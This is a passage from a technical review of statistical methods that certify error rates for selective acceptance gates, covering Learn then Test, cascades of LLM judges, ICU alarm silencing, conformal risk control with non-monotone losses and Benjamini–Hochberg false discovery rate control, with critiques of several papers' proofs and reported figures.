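It is less clear that imitating particular people causes the improvement. Jung and colleagues also ran a version with random labels on the example pairs, so the examples carried no information about anyone's preferences. On AlpacaEval, the ranking figure for GPT-4-turbo still reached 70.5%, which is most of the gain. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, random labels raised the figure only from 73.1% to 73.4%, while real preferences raised it to 75.5%. Averaging over varied prompts therefore seems to explain much of the benefit on AlpacaEval but very little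 on TL;DR.

### Each threshold is a hypothesis

The Learn then Test method (Angelopoulos et al., 2021) chooses a threshold through a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold t on a list, the hypothesis is that the accepted-set false rate at t exceeds α. The company may use t only if it can reject that hypothesis using the calibration labels.

Suppose m calibration claims score at least t, and w of them are false. If the claims are independent draws, w follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the true accepted-set false rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the exact binomial bound from the earlier examples, is the highest true rate at which w or fewer false claims would still turn up with probability at least δ. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, give it in a form that most statistics packages can compute:

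- upper bound = BetaInv(1 − δ; w + 1, m − w)

BetaInv(p; a, b) is the value that a Beta(a, b) variable stays below with probability p. The threshold passes if the upper bound is at most α.

In the running example, the strict threshold accepted 600 claims, 12 of them false, and failed a 2% target at δ = 5%. It also fails at δ = 10%, where the upper bound is just under 3%. To pass at δ = 10%, the company could have at most 7 false claims among the 600, an observed rate of about 1.2%.

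The table gives the fewest accepted and labelled claims that can certify a target, for a threshold fixed in advance.

| False claims seen | 2% target, δ = 10% | 2% target, δ = 5% | 1% target, δ = 10% | 1% target, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 149 | 230 | 299 |
| 1 | 194 | 236 | 388 | 473 |
| 2 | 265 | 313 | 531 | 628 |

Halving the target roughly doubles the number of labels needed, while halving δ increases it by 18% to 31%. Only labels on accepted claims count, so a gate that accepts 60% of claims needs about 383 labels to get 230 on accepted claims.

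A company that labels only the minimum number of accepted claims will also fail often. If 0.5% of the claims the gate accepts are false, half the 1% target, the chance of seeing no false claims among 230 is only 32%. With 531 labeled claims and up to two false ones allowed, the chance of passing rises to about 50%. A good gate needs several times the minimum number of labels to pass reliably.

### Why the order of the tests matters

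A company that tests 50 thresholds and uses the loosest one that passes has to correct for multiple testing. With the Bonferroni correction, it would test each threshold at δ/50. With fixed-sequence testing, it lists the thresholds in advance, usually from strict to loose, and tests them in that order, each at the full δ. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

In the running example, the strict threshold passes with a 3% target. The loose threshold accepts 800 claims, 19 of them false, which gives an upper bound of about 3.2%, so it fails and the company uses the strict threshold. With a 2% target, even the strict threshold fails, so the gate accepts nothing.

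No correction is necessary because the procedure stops at the first failure. A threshold is bad if its true accepted-set false rate exceeds α. To end at any bad threshold, the procedure must pass the earliest bad one on the list. The exact test passes a threshold whose true rate exceeds α with probability at most δ, so the procedure ends at a bad threshold with probability at most δ.

This argument does not require the false rate to rise steadily as the threshold loosens. Suppose a checker makes a few very confident mistakes, and the actual false rates from strict to loose are 1%, 4% and 1.5%, with a target of 2%. The procedure will probably stop at the 4% threshold and never reach the acceptable 1.5% one. The company loses some automatic acceptances, but the guarantee holds. The method therefore suits the accepted-set rate, which is not monotone.

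Jung and colleagues use this procedure but justify it by saying that the risk is "near-monotonic". Their proof also takes a bound that holds for any single threshold fixed in advance and applies it to a threshold selected using the data. The argument about the earliest bad threshold supplies the missing justification, as long as the list of thresholds doesn't depend on the calibration data.

If the first threshold in the sequence is so strict that it accepts no calibration claims, its upper bound is 100% and the sequence stops immediately. The company can use unlabelled claims, separate from the calibration set, to find a first threshold that should accept enough calibration claims.

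Wang and colleagues apply the same test to question answering, where the system either gives one answer or declines. They call the controlled quantity the FDR, but it is the accepted-set false rate. They tested five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using half of each dataset for calibration and δ = 5%. Over 100 random splits, the average error among accepted answers stayed below the target. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of its correct answers at a 15% error target. On TriviaQA, which has free-form answers, a small language model rated each answer's similarity to the reference, and answers rated sufficiently similar counted as correct. No person checked these labels, so the certificate limits disagreement with the similarity rule.

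In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CommonsenseQA, a version using the looser Hoeffding bound often scored higher for correct answers kept than one using the exact bound, even though a looser bound can never permit a more generous threshold. The likely cause is that they gave a split zero credit whenever its test error exceeded the target. The exact bound allows error closer to the target, so sampling noise pushes more splits over it.

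### From one judge to a cascade

With several judges, Jung and colleagues divide δ equally among them, so with three judges and δ = 10%, each gets a failure probability of 3.3%. They calibrate the judges in order, from cheapest to strongest. They set the cheapest judge's threshold using the whole calibration set, and each later judge's threshold using only the pairs that all earlier judges declined, because those are the pairs it will evaluate in use.

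Each judge's accepted-set false rate is then at most α, except with probability 3.3%. The whole cascade's rate is an average of the judges' rates, weighted by how many verdicts each judge gives, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The chance that any of the three judges' rates exceeds α is at most 3 × 3.3% = 10%.

This proof also has a small gap. It assumes that the pairs left to calibrate the next judge are a fresh random sample, but the labels used to set the cheap judge's threshold also determine which pairs are left. Using a separate calibration sample for each judge would fix this but would require more labels.

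The experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, all long superseded, so the acceptance rates are of historical interest, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the models. Jung and colleagues repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits with δ = 10%, calibrating on 500 labelled pairs for TL;DR and ChatArena and 392 for Auto-J. ChatArena consists of real conversations between users and chatbots, and Auto-J is a curated test of LLM judges that also allows ties.

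| Dataset | Target agreement | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the target | Verdicts from Mistral-7B / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 28% / 28% / 44% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 24% / 59% / 18% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 49% / 22% / 29% |

When GPT-4-turbo judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time on ChatArena and 63% on Auto-J, well short of these targets. Simpler thresholds, set without the test, often missed the target on ChatArena. Taking GPT-4-turbo's confidence at face value and accepting every judgment above 0.85 gave a 95% acceptance rate but met the target on only one split in a thousand. Choosing the loosest threshold with an observed error below 15% met it on 54% of splits, about what one would expect from a rule with no safety margin.

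The averages are closer to the target than this test should allow. On ChatArena, accepted verdicts agreed with people 85.8% of the time on average, against a target of 85%. About 316 of the 500 calibration pairs would have been above the thresholds. With 316 pairs and δ = 10%, a single exact test supports a 15% error target only if at most 38 verdicts (12%) are wrong, and dividing δ among three judges makes the test stricter. The average agreement should therefore have been around 88%, with a lower acceptance rate. The published acceptance rates may be somewhat higher than the procedure as described would produce.

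The savings depend on the number of simulated annotators. With one per judge and an 80% target on ChatArena, the cascade accepted 77.6% of pairs at about a fifth of the cost of running GPT-4-turbo once on everything. A cascade without GPT-4-turbo accepted 68.3% at about an eighth of the cost. But with five annotators and an 85% target, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4-turbo pass and accepted only slightly more pairs than with one annotator (63.2% against 60.9%). These costs exclude human review of the pairs that the cascade declined.

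Jung and colleagues also calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, which breaks the theorem's assumption that both samples come from the same source. At every target level they tried, more than 90% of splits still met the target. With an 85% target, acceptance fell to 55.4%. These results are reassuring for new chatbots that resemble the old ones, but the theorem does not cover such cases.

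### What agreement with people certifies

To see which pairs the cascade declined, Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements on each of 600 ChatArena pairs. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on pairs that received a verdict, compared with 82% on declined pairs. The score therefore picks out questions on which people disagree, and Jung and colleagues found no sign that it depended on superficial features such as answer length.

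Scoring a verdict only against the majority label ignores how many annotators disagreed. In one of the paper's examples, Mistral-7B's verdict on a pair of summaries counts as fully correct because it matched the majority, even though only 60% of the annotators were in that majority. On ChatArena, one person labeled each calibration pair, so the certificate there limits disagreement with whoever happened to label the pair.

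Agreement with human annotators also differs from accuracy. In another example, a user asks who "Nicola Tesla" is. One chatbot replies only that Tesla was a great electrical engineer. The other gives a full paragraph that calls Tesla "she" and credits him with discovering alternating current. Mistral-7B preferred the paragraph, and so did every human annotator. This verdict counts as correct under the guarantee, which is reasonable if the question is which answer people like more. But a company that used such verdicts to decide which factual statements to publish would be certifying agreement with human preferences rather than accuracy.

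### The price of trying many thresholds

Fixed-sequence testing works best when one number controls how cautious the gate is. If two numbers control it, their combinations have no obvious order from strict to loose, so a company may have to test every combination and correct for multiple testing. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured this drawback in a medical application.

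Intensive-care monitors sound an alarm when they detect ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. In the dataset that Syed and Yasaei used, 71% of 5,037 such alarms were false. Their gate silences an alarm when a model gives a low probability that it is genuine. Here the claim is "this alarm is false", accepting the claim means silencing the alarm, and accepting a false claim means silencing a genuine alarm. They wanted at most 5% of silenced alarms to be genuine, with δ = 5%.

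The gate had 59 possible thresholds on the probability and 15 on a second score for the quality of the signal, for a total of 885 combinations. A Bonferroni correction across all of them tests each at δ/885, or about 0.006%. If no silenced alarm in the calibration set is genuine, a single threshold fixed in advance needs 59 silenced alarms to pass. Correcting for 59 candidates raises that number to 138, and correcting for 885 raises it to 191. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the increase can determine whether any threshold passes when labels are scarce.

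Skipping the correction also has a drawback. The next table compares three rules for choosing among the 59 probability thresholds, over 15 runs (five data splits, each with three random seeds).

| Rule | Runs with a usable threshold | Of those, within 5% on new data | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at most 5% | 15 | 5 | 82.8% |
| Exact bound, no correction | 14 | 11 | 71.7% |
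| Exact bound with Bonferroni | 14 | 14 | 57.3% |

The corrected test suppressed far fewer false alarms, but it was the only one of the three rules that stayed within the limit in every run where it found a threshold.

Syed and Yasaei then tried a stricter arrangement, using one part of the labelled data to select the threshold and a separate part to certify it. With the full grid of 885 combinations, only 1 of 15 runs obtained a certificate. With a grid of 30 probability thresholds, 7 runs did. With a grid of 3, only 1 did, because the grid was too coarse to contain a good threshold. When they let the selection data choose the grid as well as the threshold, 8 of 15 runs succeeded. The average share of false alarms silenced rose from 3.9% to 28.7%, counting a run without a certificate as zero.

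The improvement from 1 to 8 certified runs is due more to the poor starting point than to the new rule. The rule beat the best fixed grid by only one run, and with a 10% target it certified 10 runs while the full grid certified 12. Syed and Yasaei acknowledge that they devised the rule after seeing the full grid fail. The 15 runs also share the same alarms, so they are not independent trials.

Part of the penalty in this arrangement was also avoidable. The final test checks only one candidate on fresh labels, so it is valid at the full δ no matter how many candidates were considered earlier. The size of the grid still mattered because a candidate first had to pass a corrected test on the selection data. A company with two separate samples could skip that first test, choose its threshold on one sample by any rule, and test it once on the other.

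Splitting the labels, however, leaves fewer for certification. Syed and Yasaei also tried using all their calibration labels both to select and to certify, with the Bonferroni correction. The full grid then succeeded in 11 of 15 runs, and the 59 probability thresholds alone succeeded in 14. The signal-quality score did not improve the results in any of their comparisons, so the larger grid only added candidates. For this gate, testing fewer thresholds on all the labels worked better than either the large grid or the split.

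They rejected fixed-sequence testing because an earlier version of their system had certified nothing with it. In 15 of 18 runs, the strictest threshold silenced no alarms, so the procedure stopped at its first step. The problem was the starting point, and they did not try a sequence that began at a threshold with enough silenced alarms to pass. That might have avoided most of the correction's penalty.

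Syed and Yasaei had roughly 1,550 labelled alarms. They estimate that certifying the 5% target in every run would take about 4,000 with 885 candidates and 2,000 with 59. The binomial calculation treats alarms as independent, although the 5,037 alarms come from 2,260 recordings. They checked the effect by resampling whole recordings, which changed no decisions, but they present this as a sensitivity analysis, not a second certificate.

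A small accepted-set rate can still mean many missed emergencies. With the full grid, all the calibration labels and a 5% target, the gate silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms across the runs, or 2.4%. Doubling the target to 10% raised this to 690, or 16%, because the looser gate silences many more alarms and a larger share of the alarms it silences are genuine.

### Choosing among many answers

Judges often have to pick the best of ten or twenty answers, not just two. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that a judge's confidence predicts human agreement less well as the number of answers grows. This is because the judge has to spread its probability over more answers, several of which may be nearly as good as the best.

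Their method first uses split conformal prediction to shortlist the judge's top k answers, with k calibrated so that the shortlist contains the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α. It then measures how far the judge's choice leads the other answers on the shortlist, and gives a verdict only if this margin exceeds a threshold. Fixed-sequence testing with the exact bound sets the threshold so that, among accepted cases where the shortlist contains the human favourite, at most a share ε of the choices are wrong.

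Combining the two stages gives an agreement rate of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 81% when ε and α are both 10%. This bound needs an extra assumption because the conformal guarantee limits how often the shortlist misses the favourite over all cases, and the limit must also hold among accepted cases. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that misses become less common as the margin grows, and their data support this.

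Without the assumption, the bound is weaker. If the system accepts 70% of cases and all the misses are among them, the miss rate for accepted cases could be 10%/70%, or about 14%, and the guaranteed agreement would be only 77%. A simpler approach that avoids the assumption would be to fix k in advance, keep the margin as the score, and apply the exact test directly to all accepted choices with a 19% error limit. The company could do this because the calibration labels show whether the final choice was right.

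The experiments used ten candidates, an 81% target and δ = 10%. On TL;DR, GPT-OSS-120B matched the human favourite 58% of the time when it had to choose in every case. The two-stage system accepted 70% of cases and met the target on 96.8% of random splits, compared with 56% and 76.4% for a single-stage system with the same kind of margin score. A two-stage cascade of three Qwen models accepted 78% of cases, compared with 64% for the largest of them alone.

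Li and colleagues attribute the single-stage system's low success rates to the broken relationship between confidence and agreement. That can explain why a gate accepts fewer cases, but fixed-sequence testing remains valid because it doesn't depend on that relationship. Some shortfall is normal because each test half is only a sample. With equal calibration and test halves, a valid method would meet the target on roughly 80% of splits. Several single-stage results are far below that, including one at 48%.

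Some of the reported figures also cannot come from the same set of splits. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, single-stage GPT-OSS-120B had an average agreement of 86% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The 81% target is nearly four standard deviations lower, so more than 90% of splits must have met it, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the reported share is 79.3%. Splits in which the gate accepted nothing may have been counted as failures but left out of the averages. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the higher acceptance rates are better evidence for the two-stage method than the difference in success rates.

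## Selective classifiers and an average bound on accepted errors

Testing every threshold with an exact bound protects a company against an unlucky calibration sample, but sends many correct claims to reviewers. A company that only needs to meet its target on average should be able to accept more claims. Ordinary conformal risk control guarantees an average bound, but only for losses that never rise with the threshold, and the accepted-set false rate sometimes rises. In February 2026, Angelopoulos proposed a way around this restriction and tested it on ImageNet.

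The classifier was ResNet-152, a standard image-recognition network, and each claim was that the network had labelled an image correctly. The score was the network's highest predicted probability. Angelopoulos used 1,000 labelled images to set a threshold, aiming for at least 90% accuracy among the accepted labels, and repeated this on 100 resamplings of the data. A plain rule, which takes the loosest threshold whose observed error is within the target, gave accuracy slightly below 90%, and a corrected version gave accuracy slightly above it. Learn then Test, with δ = 10%, was the most conservative of the three, and its results varied more. The estimated correction was only 0.006, so Angelopoulos considers the plain rule essentially safe in this example. Whether that holds elsewhere depends on how well the score ranks errors.

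### A loss that can rise or fall

In the running example, the strict threshold accepts 600 claims, 12 of them false. If 5 of those 12 are among the 100 highest-scoring claims, tightening the gate to accept only those 100 raises the false rate from 2% to 5%. The rate rises because the tighter gate drops 493 true claims along with the other 7 false ones.

The accepted-set false rate is also a ratio, while conformal risk control works with an average over claims. Angelopoulos therefore uses this loss:

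- L(t) = 1{accepted and false} − α · 1{accepted} + α

Each 1{...} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The loss is 1 for an accepted false claim, 0 for an accepted true claim, and α for a claim that goes to a person. Its average is at most α exactly when P(accepted and false) ≤ α · P(accepted), that is, when the false rate among accepted claims is at most α. With α = 10%, the loss for an accepted true claim is 0.1 below α and the loss for an accepted false claim is 0.9 above it, so it takes nine accepted true claims to offset one accepted false claim.

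As the threshold rises past a claim, the claim's loss rises from 0 to α if the claim is true and falls from 1 to α if it is false. The proof of ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply here because it requires every claim's loss to move in the same direction.

In 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues showed how badly the ordinary rule can fail without that property. In their counterexample, each item's loss at every threshold except the safest is an independent coin flip that comes up 1 with a probability above α. A rule that searches enough thresholds will find one with low calibration losses by chance. With 100 calibration items, a 10% target and a true loss of 20% at each risky threshold, searching 100 thresholds gives an expected loss of about 4%, but searching 1,000 gives 18%. Raising the true loss can bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum.

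Real gates are less erratic, because two neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same claims. But the accepted-set rate can still look low in the calibration data by chance. Suppose 15% of claims are false, the target is 10%, and the checker assigns scores at random. Then 15% of the accepted claims are false at any threshold, so the gate should accept nothing. Occasionally, though, nearly all the top-scoring calibration claims will be true, and a rule that uses their labels to set the threshold will accept some claims.

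Any rule that learns its threshold from a finite number of labels, and that ever accepts anything, will sometimes accept claims by chance when the checker is useless. Those claims will be false at the base rate, which can be above α. No such rule can therefore guarantee, without slack, that the average false rate among accepted claims is at most α for every distribution and every score. A high-probability guarantee is still possible because δ covers the samples on which these chance acceptances occur. An average guarantee needs some slack or an assumption about the score.

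Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggested a fix for non-monotone losses, which replaces each claim's loss with the largest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. The fix is valid, but it is useless here because an accepted true claim would have a loss of α instead of 0. True claims would then add nothing to the budget, and the gate would never accept any claims.

### How far the threshold moves when one claim is missing

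Angelopoulos derives the slack from the stability of the rule, which is how much the loss changes when one claim is removed from calibration. Suppose we pool the n calibration claims with the new claim, leave out each of the n + 1 claims in turn, set the threshold from the rest, and record the loss on the missing claim. Under exchangeability, the new claim's expected loss equals the expected average of these losses. If this average exceeds the loss from a single threshold set on the whole pool by at most β, then a company can keep the new claim's expected loss at or below α by keeping the whole-pool loss at or below α − β. For monotone losses β is zero, and the result reduces to the ordinary theorem.

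For a selective classifier, β depends on how far the threshold moves. Sort the pile by score, and let K be the largest number of places by which the threshold shifts when any one claim is missing. A claim's loss changes only if the threshold crosses it. At most K claims on either side can be crossed, and each loss changes by at most the larger of α and 1 − α. This gives:

- β ≤ 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K]/(n + 1)

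With a 10% target and 1,000 calibration claims, every place that the threshold moves adds about 0.18 percentage points to the bound.

K is small when the error rate rises quickly around the threshold. Suppose 30% of the claims just below the threshold are false. Leaving out one accepted false claim frees 0.9 of the budget, and each additional claim uses 0.2 on average, so the threshold moves by four or five places. If only 11% of those claims are false, each uses 0.01 on average and the threshold moves by about 90 places. The bound on β is about 0.8 percentage points in the first case and 16 in the second.

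Much larger jumps are possible. Suppose the loosest threshold that meets a 10% target accepts 900 claims, exactly 90 of them false, and the next loosest that meets it accepts only 100. Removing one true claim from the 800 that only the looser threshold accepts raises the error rate to 90/899, just over the target, and the gate then accepts 100 claims instead of 900. Angelopoulos bounds E[K] by counting the positions where the running error rate lies in a thin band near α, but this count can miss such a jump because few of the positions in between need to lie in the band. The argument is better treated as an intuition for why good rankings are stable.

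Angelopoulos estimated the β of 0.006 for ImageNet directly with the bootstrap rather than from the bound on K. The bootstrap draws new samples with replacement from the calibration data and repeats the leave-one-out exercise on each. It gave about 0.00007 for a smoother loss, the share of wrongly marked pixels in images of polyps. Nobody has proved that the bootstrap estimate is valid here, and Angelopoulos lists this as future work. The corrected rule is therefore proved only for a known β, and its support with an estimated β is experimental.

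The correction also matters more when the gate accepts a smaller share of claims. The loss averages over all claims, including those sent to people, so a limit of α + β on the loss allows a false rate among accepted claims of up to (α + β) divided by the acceptance rate. Angelopoulos's formula for selective accuracy omits this division. If the gate accepts half of the claims, a β of 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points, adds 1.2 percentage points to the limit on that false rate.

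### SCOPE and judges that read each pair twice

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the same idea to LLM judges that compare two answers. Such judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so SCOPE shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities that answer A is better. If the judge gives A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and 5% when it comes second, the average is 50%, and the pair counts as completely uncertain.

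Badshah and colleagues turn this average into an entropy, which is highest at 50% and falls towards 0% and 100%. The distance from 50% would give the same ranking. The method runs the model twice per pair and needs its probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

If a threshold accepts A calibration verdicts, F of them wrong, SCOPE uses the loosest threshold for which:

- F ≤ αA − 1

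With 500 accepted verdicts and a 10% target, this allows 49 errors, one fewer than the plain rule allows. Badshah and colleagues present a theorem that, for any exchangeable data, the error rate among accepted verdicts is then at most α on average.

The useless checker is a counterexample to this theorem as stated. With 15% of verdicts wrong, a 10% target and random scores, SCOPE's rule would accept something in about 37% of calibrations, and 15% of what it accepted would be wrong. The proof wrongly equates the expected loss on a new verdict with the average loss over all n + 1 verdicts at the same threshold. The threshold was chosen to fit n of those verdicts, so it tends to fit them better than the new one. Angelopoulos's argument avoids this mistake by choosing the threshold again each time a different claim is left out, and β measures the difference.

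The experiments are still good evidence that the rule works on average when the score is reasonable. Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 pairs without ties from each of three benchmarks, used half for calibration, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. With a 10% target, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges on all three benchmarks. The table shows the acceptance rates.

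| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 46.6% | 55.1% | 58.3% |

Without a gate, the judges were wrong on 22% to 27% of the MT-Bench pairs and 12% to 24% of the RewardBench pairs, which explains much of the difference between those rows. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, the gate accepted only 1.8% of pairs for the smallest judge and 7.2% for the largest.

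Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a rule with no finite-sample correction. In that comparison, the uncorrected rule used a different score, the judge's probability from a single reading. With the same score, the loosest uncorrected threshold would accept at least as many verdicts as SCOPE, because SCOPE's condition is stricter. The gain must therefore come from reading each pair twice, not from the calibration.

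Reading twice also ranked verdicts better than Simulated Annotators, the method of Jung and colleagues. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the chance that a correct verdict scored above a wrong one was 78% with reading twice and 60% with Simulated Annotators. But Badshah and colleagues scored the simulated panel by the share of its five votes that agreed, which can take only three values. Jung and colleagues averaged the panel's probabilities, which gives a much finer ranking, so the comparison probably understates how well their method ranks verdicts.

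### Fixed grids and very large samples

Another way to get the slack is to limit how many thresholds the rule can search. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, consider a list of m thresholds and any loss between 0 and 1. If the claims are independent draws and the last threshold on the list is safe on average, the ordinary rule's expected loss is at most α + D, where:

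- D = √(ln(2m)/2n) + 1/(2√(2n · ln(2m)))

This needs no bootstrap and no assumption about stability. D grows very slowly with the number of thresholds and shrinks slowly with the number of labels. For 100 thresholds, it is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 labels, 1.8 points with 10,000, and one point with about 32,000. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the ordinary rule can overshoot by an amount of this order, but only for some distributions, and a gate with a good score may overshoot by far less.

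Running the rule at α − D would remove the overshoot, but the theorem then requires the safest threshold to have an expected loss of at most α − D. An acceptance gate can't guarantee this, because its safest option is to accept nothing, which gives a loss of exactly α under the definition above. Only the version of the theorem that allows the overshoot applies, and dividing by the acceptance rate makes its bound weak. With 1,000 labels, a 10% target and half of the claims accepted, it limits the false rate among accepted claims to about 21%.

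Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, guarantee an accepted-set error rate of at most α only in the limit of infinitely many calibration claims, and only if the acceptance rate doesn't shrink to zero. Their rule uses a threshold only if it and every stricter threshold meet the target on the calibration data, with a small correction that vanishes as the sample grows. This keeps the rule from choosing an isolated threshold that meets the target by chance.

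They tested the rule on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. With a 15% target, the average error was 14.3% on CoQA and 13.8% on MedMCQA, and the error exceeded the target on about one split in ten. With LEC, the earlier method that supplied SCOPE's calibration rule, the error exceeded the target on about one split in five.

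These figures need caution because the rule as printed can't accept anything at a 15% target unless scores tie. The strictest threshold accepts one calibration answer, which adds only 0.15 to the budget even if it is right, and the correction requires about 0.85. That threshold therefore fails, so every looser one fails too.

When Lin and Dong dropped the requirement about stricter thresholds, their rule became almost identical to LEC's, with allowances that differ by less than one wrong answer. Yet on CoQA they report an average error of 16.4% for one rule and 14.8% for the other, a gap that is just as hard to explain. Ignoring isolated lucky thresholds is sensible, but the experiments don't establish how much it helps.

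### When an average is enough

The table compares the rules by how many errors they allow, assuming a 10% target and a threshold that accepts 800 of 1,000 calibration claims.

| Rule | False claims allowed among the 800 | Observed false rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rule, no correction | 80 | 10% |
| SCOPE | 79 | 9.9% |
| Stability correction of 0.006 | 74 | 9.3% |
| Exact test, δ = 10%, threshold fixed in advance | 68 | 8.5% |
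| Grid correction, 100 thresholds | 22 | 2.8% |

The grid correction provides only an average guarantee, but it is far stricter than the exact test because it has to cover any bounded loss and relies on Hoeffding's inequality. I see no reason to prefer it for an ordinary acceptance gate with 1,000 labels.

The choice between the exact test and the rules above it in the table depends on what happens when one gate misses its target. If a gate accepts about 500 of 1,000 calibration claims at a 10% target, the true share of false claims among those it accepts varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 percentage points. SCOPE's correction lowers the observed rate by only 0.2 points, so over 40% of such gates would exceed the 10% target, most of these by a point or two.

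Aldirawi and colleagues saw the same pattern in an object-detection test with 2,500 calibration images. Their loss combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many. The plain rule's loss averaged close to the 33% target but exceeded it on 48% of 3,000 random splits. The stability correction reduced this share only to 45%, while the grid correction reduced it to about 1%. Some splits exceeded the target because of noise in the 800 test images.

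An average guarantee is enough when errors from many separate calibrations add up and nobody depends on any single calibration. This is true for a research group that compares chatbots every week with fresh labels, and for a company that calibrates a gate for each of 100 customers but cares only about its total number of errors. If the company's gates are similar in size and their calibration samples are independent, the standard deviation of the combined error rate is only about 0.13 percentage points. The combined rate can be slightly higher than the average of the individual rates, because a lucky calibration sample produces a looser gate, which accepts more claims and makes more errors.

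However, each of those 100 customers has only one gate, so they would have reason to ask for the high-probability form. In the table, the exact test allows such a customer 68 errors, compared with 80 under the plain rule. This stricter limit is a modest drawback if the score ranks claims well.

That penalty grows when a gate accepts few claims. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* certifies the accepted-set risk and a minimum acceptance rate together, using a bound that adapts to how much the losses vary. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, it reports certified acceptance 22 percentage points higher than a Hoeffding-based rule could reach. On ADE20K, another image dataset, the Hoeffding-based rule did better.

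## Radiology reports, dataset labels and the false discovery rate of a batch

A rule that limits the average false rate among accepted claims needs some slack, because even a gate with a useless checker will sometimes accept something by chance. The false discovery rate (FDR) avoids this problem. It is the share of a batch's accepted claims that are false, averaged over batches, and a batch with no acceptances counts as zero. Methods that control the FDR set a new threshold for each batch, using the batch's scores and the labelled claims.

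Suppose a hospital has a model that drafts a report for every chest X-ray, and it wants to send the reliable drafts straight to the treating doctors and leave the rest to radiologists. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) proposes a method for this. Here the claim is that each draft agrees with the report an expert would have written, and the method limits the FDR among the drafts it accepts. It builds on conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023 for tasks such as shortlisting job applicants and drug candidates.

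### From labelled reports to p-values

The hospital starts with X-rays that already have a radiologist's report and that the model did not see in training. It labels each of the model's drafts by comparing it with the radiologist's report. Gui and colleagues split these labelled drafts at random. In their main experiments, they use 50% to train a predictor of whether a draft is right, 20% to tune the predictor's inputs, and 30% as the calibration set.

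The predictor is the checker, and its output is the score. The predictor can be as simple as a logistic regression, and most of its inputs measure how consistent the drafting model is. The drafting model writes ten reports for each X-ray, and the predictor learns how strongly agreement among them indicates that the first report is right.

The method then gives each new claim a conformal p-value, which compares its score with those of the false calibration claims:

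- p = (1 + number of false calibration claims that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n counts all the calibration claims, true and false. If 12 of 1,000 calibration claims are false and score at least as high as the new claim, then p = 13/1,001, or about 1.3%. A small p-value means false claims rarely score that high.

Conformal risk control compares the same fraction with its target when it screens proof steps, so the p-value is the lowest joint-rate target at which it would accept the claim. Accepting every claim with a p-value of at most 5% would keep the joint false-accept rate at or below 5%, but would not limit the share of false claims among those accepted.

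### The Benjamini–Hochberg step

To limit that share, Conformal Alignment passes the p-values to a procedure that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. For a batch of m claims, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

- the k-th smallest p-value ≤ αk/m

It accepts the k claims with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no k qualifies.

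In a batch of 500 with a 5% target, the gate accepts a claim with a p-value of 13/1,001 only if at least 130 claims have p-values that small or smaller. Based on the calibration set, about 13 in 1,001 claims are false and score this high, or about 6.5 in a batch of 500. Those 6.5 estimated false claims would be 5% of 130 accepted claims, but 6.5% of 100.

With 1,000 calibration claims, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. The gate can accept a claim with that p-value only if it accepts at least nine others from this batch, so it accepts either no claims or at least ten.

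The strict threshold in the running example also has 12 false calibration claims above it. It accepts 60% of claims, so it should accept about 300 in a batch of 500. An estimated 2.2% of those accepted claims are false, which meets a 5% target but not a 2% target. Meeting the 2% target would require 325 acceptances.

### Why the false share stays below the target

Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, describe the procedure as a process of elimination, which makes the proof easier to follow. Put the calibration claims and the batch in one pile and remove claims one by one, starting with the lowest score. At any point, let F be the number of false calibration claims left in the pile, V the number of false batch claims left, and R the number of all batch claims left. The company knows F and R but not V. It stops when this estimate first falls to α or below, and accepts the R remaining batch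 claims:

- estimated false share = (m/(n + 1)) × (F + 1)/R

The actual false share, V/R, equals the estimate times (n + 1)/m times V/(F + 1). The estimate is at most α when the company stops, so the FDR is at most α if the average of V/(F + 1) at that point is at most m/(n + 1).

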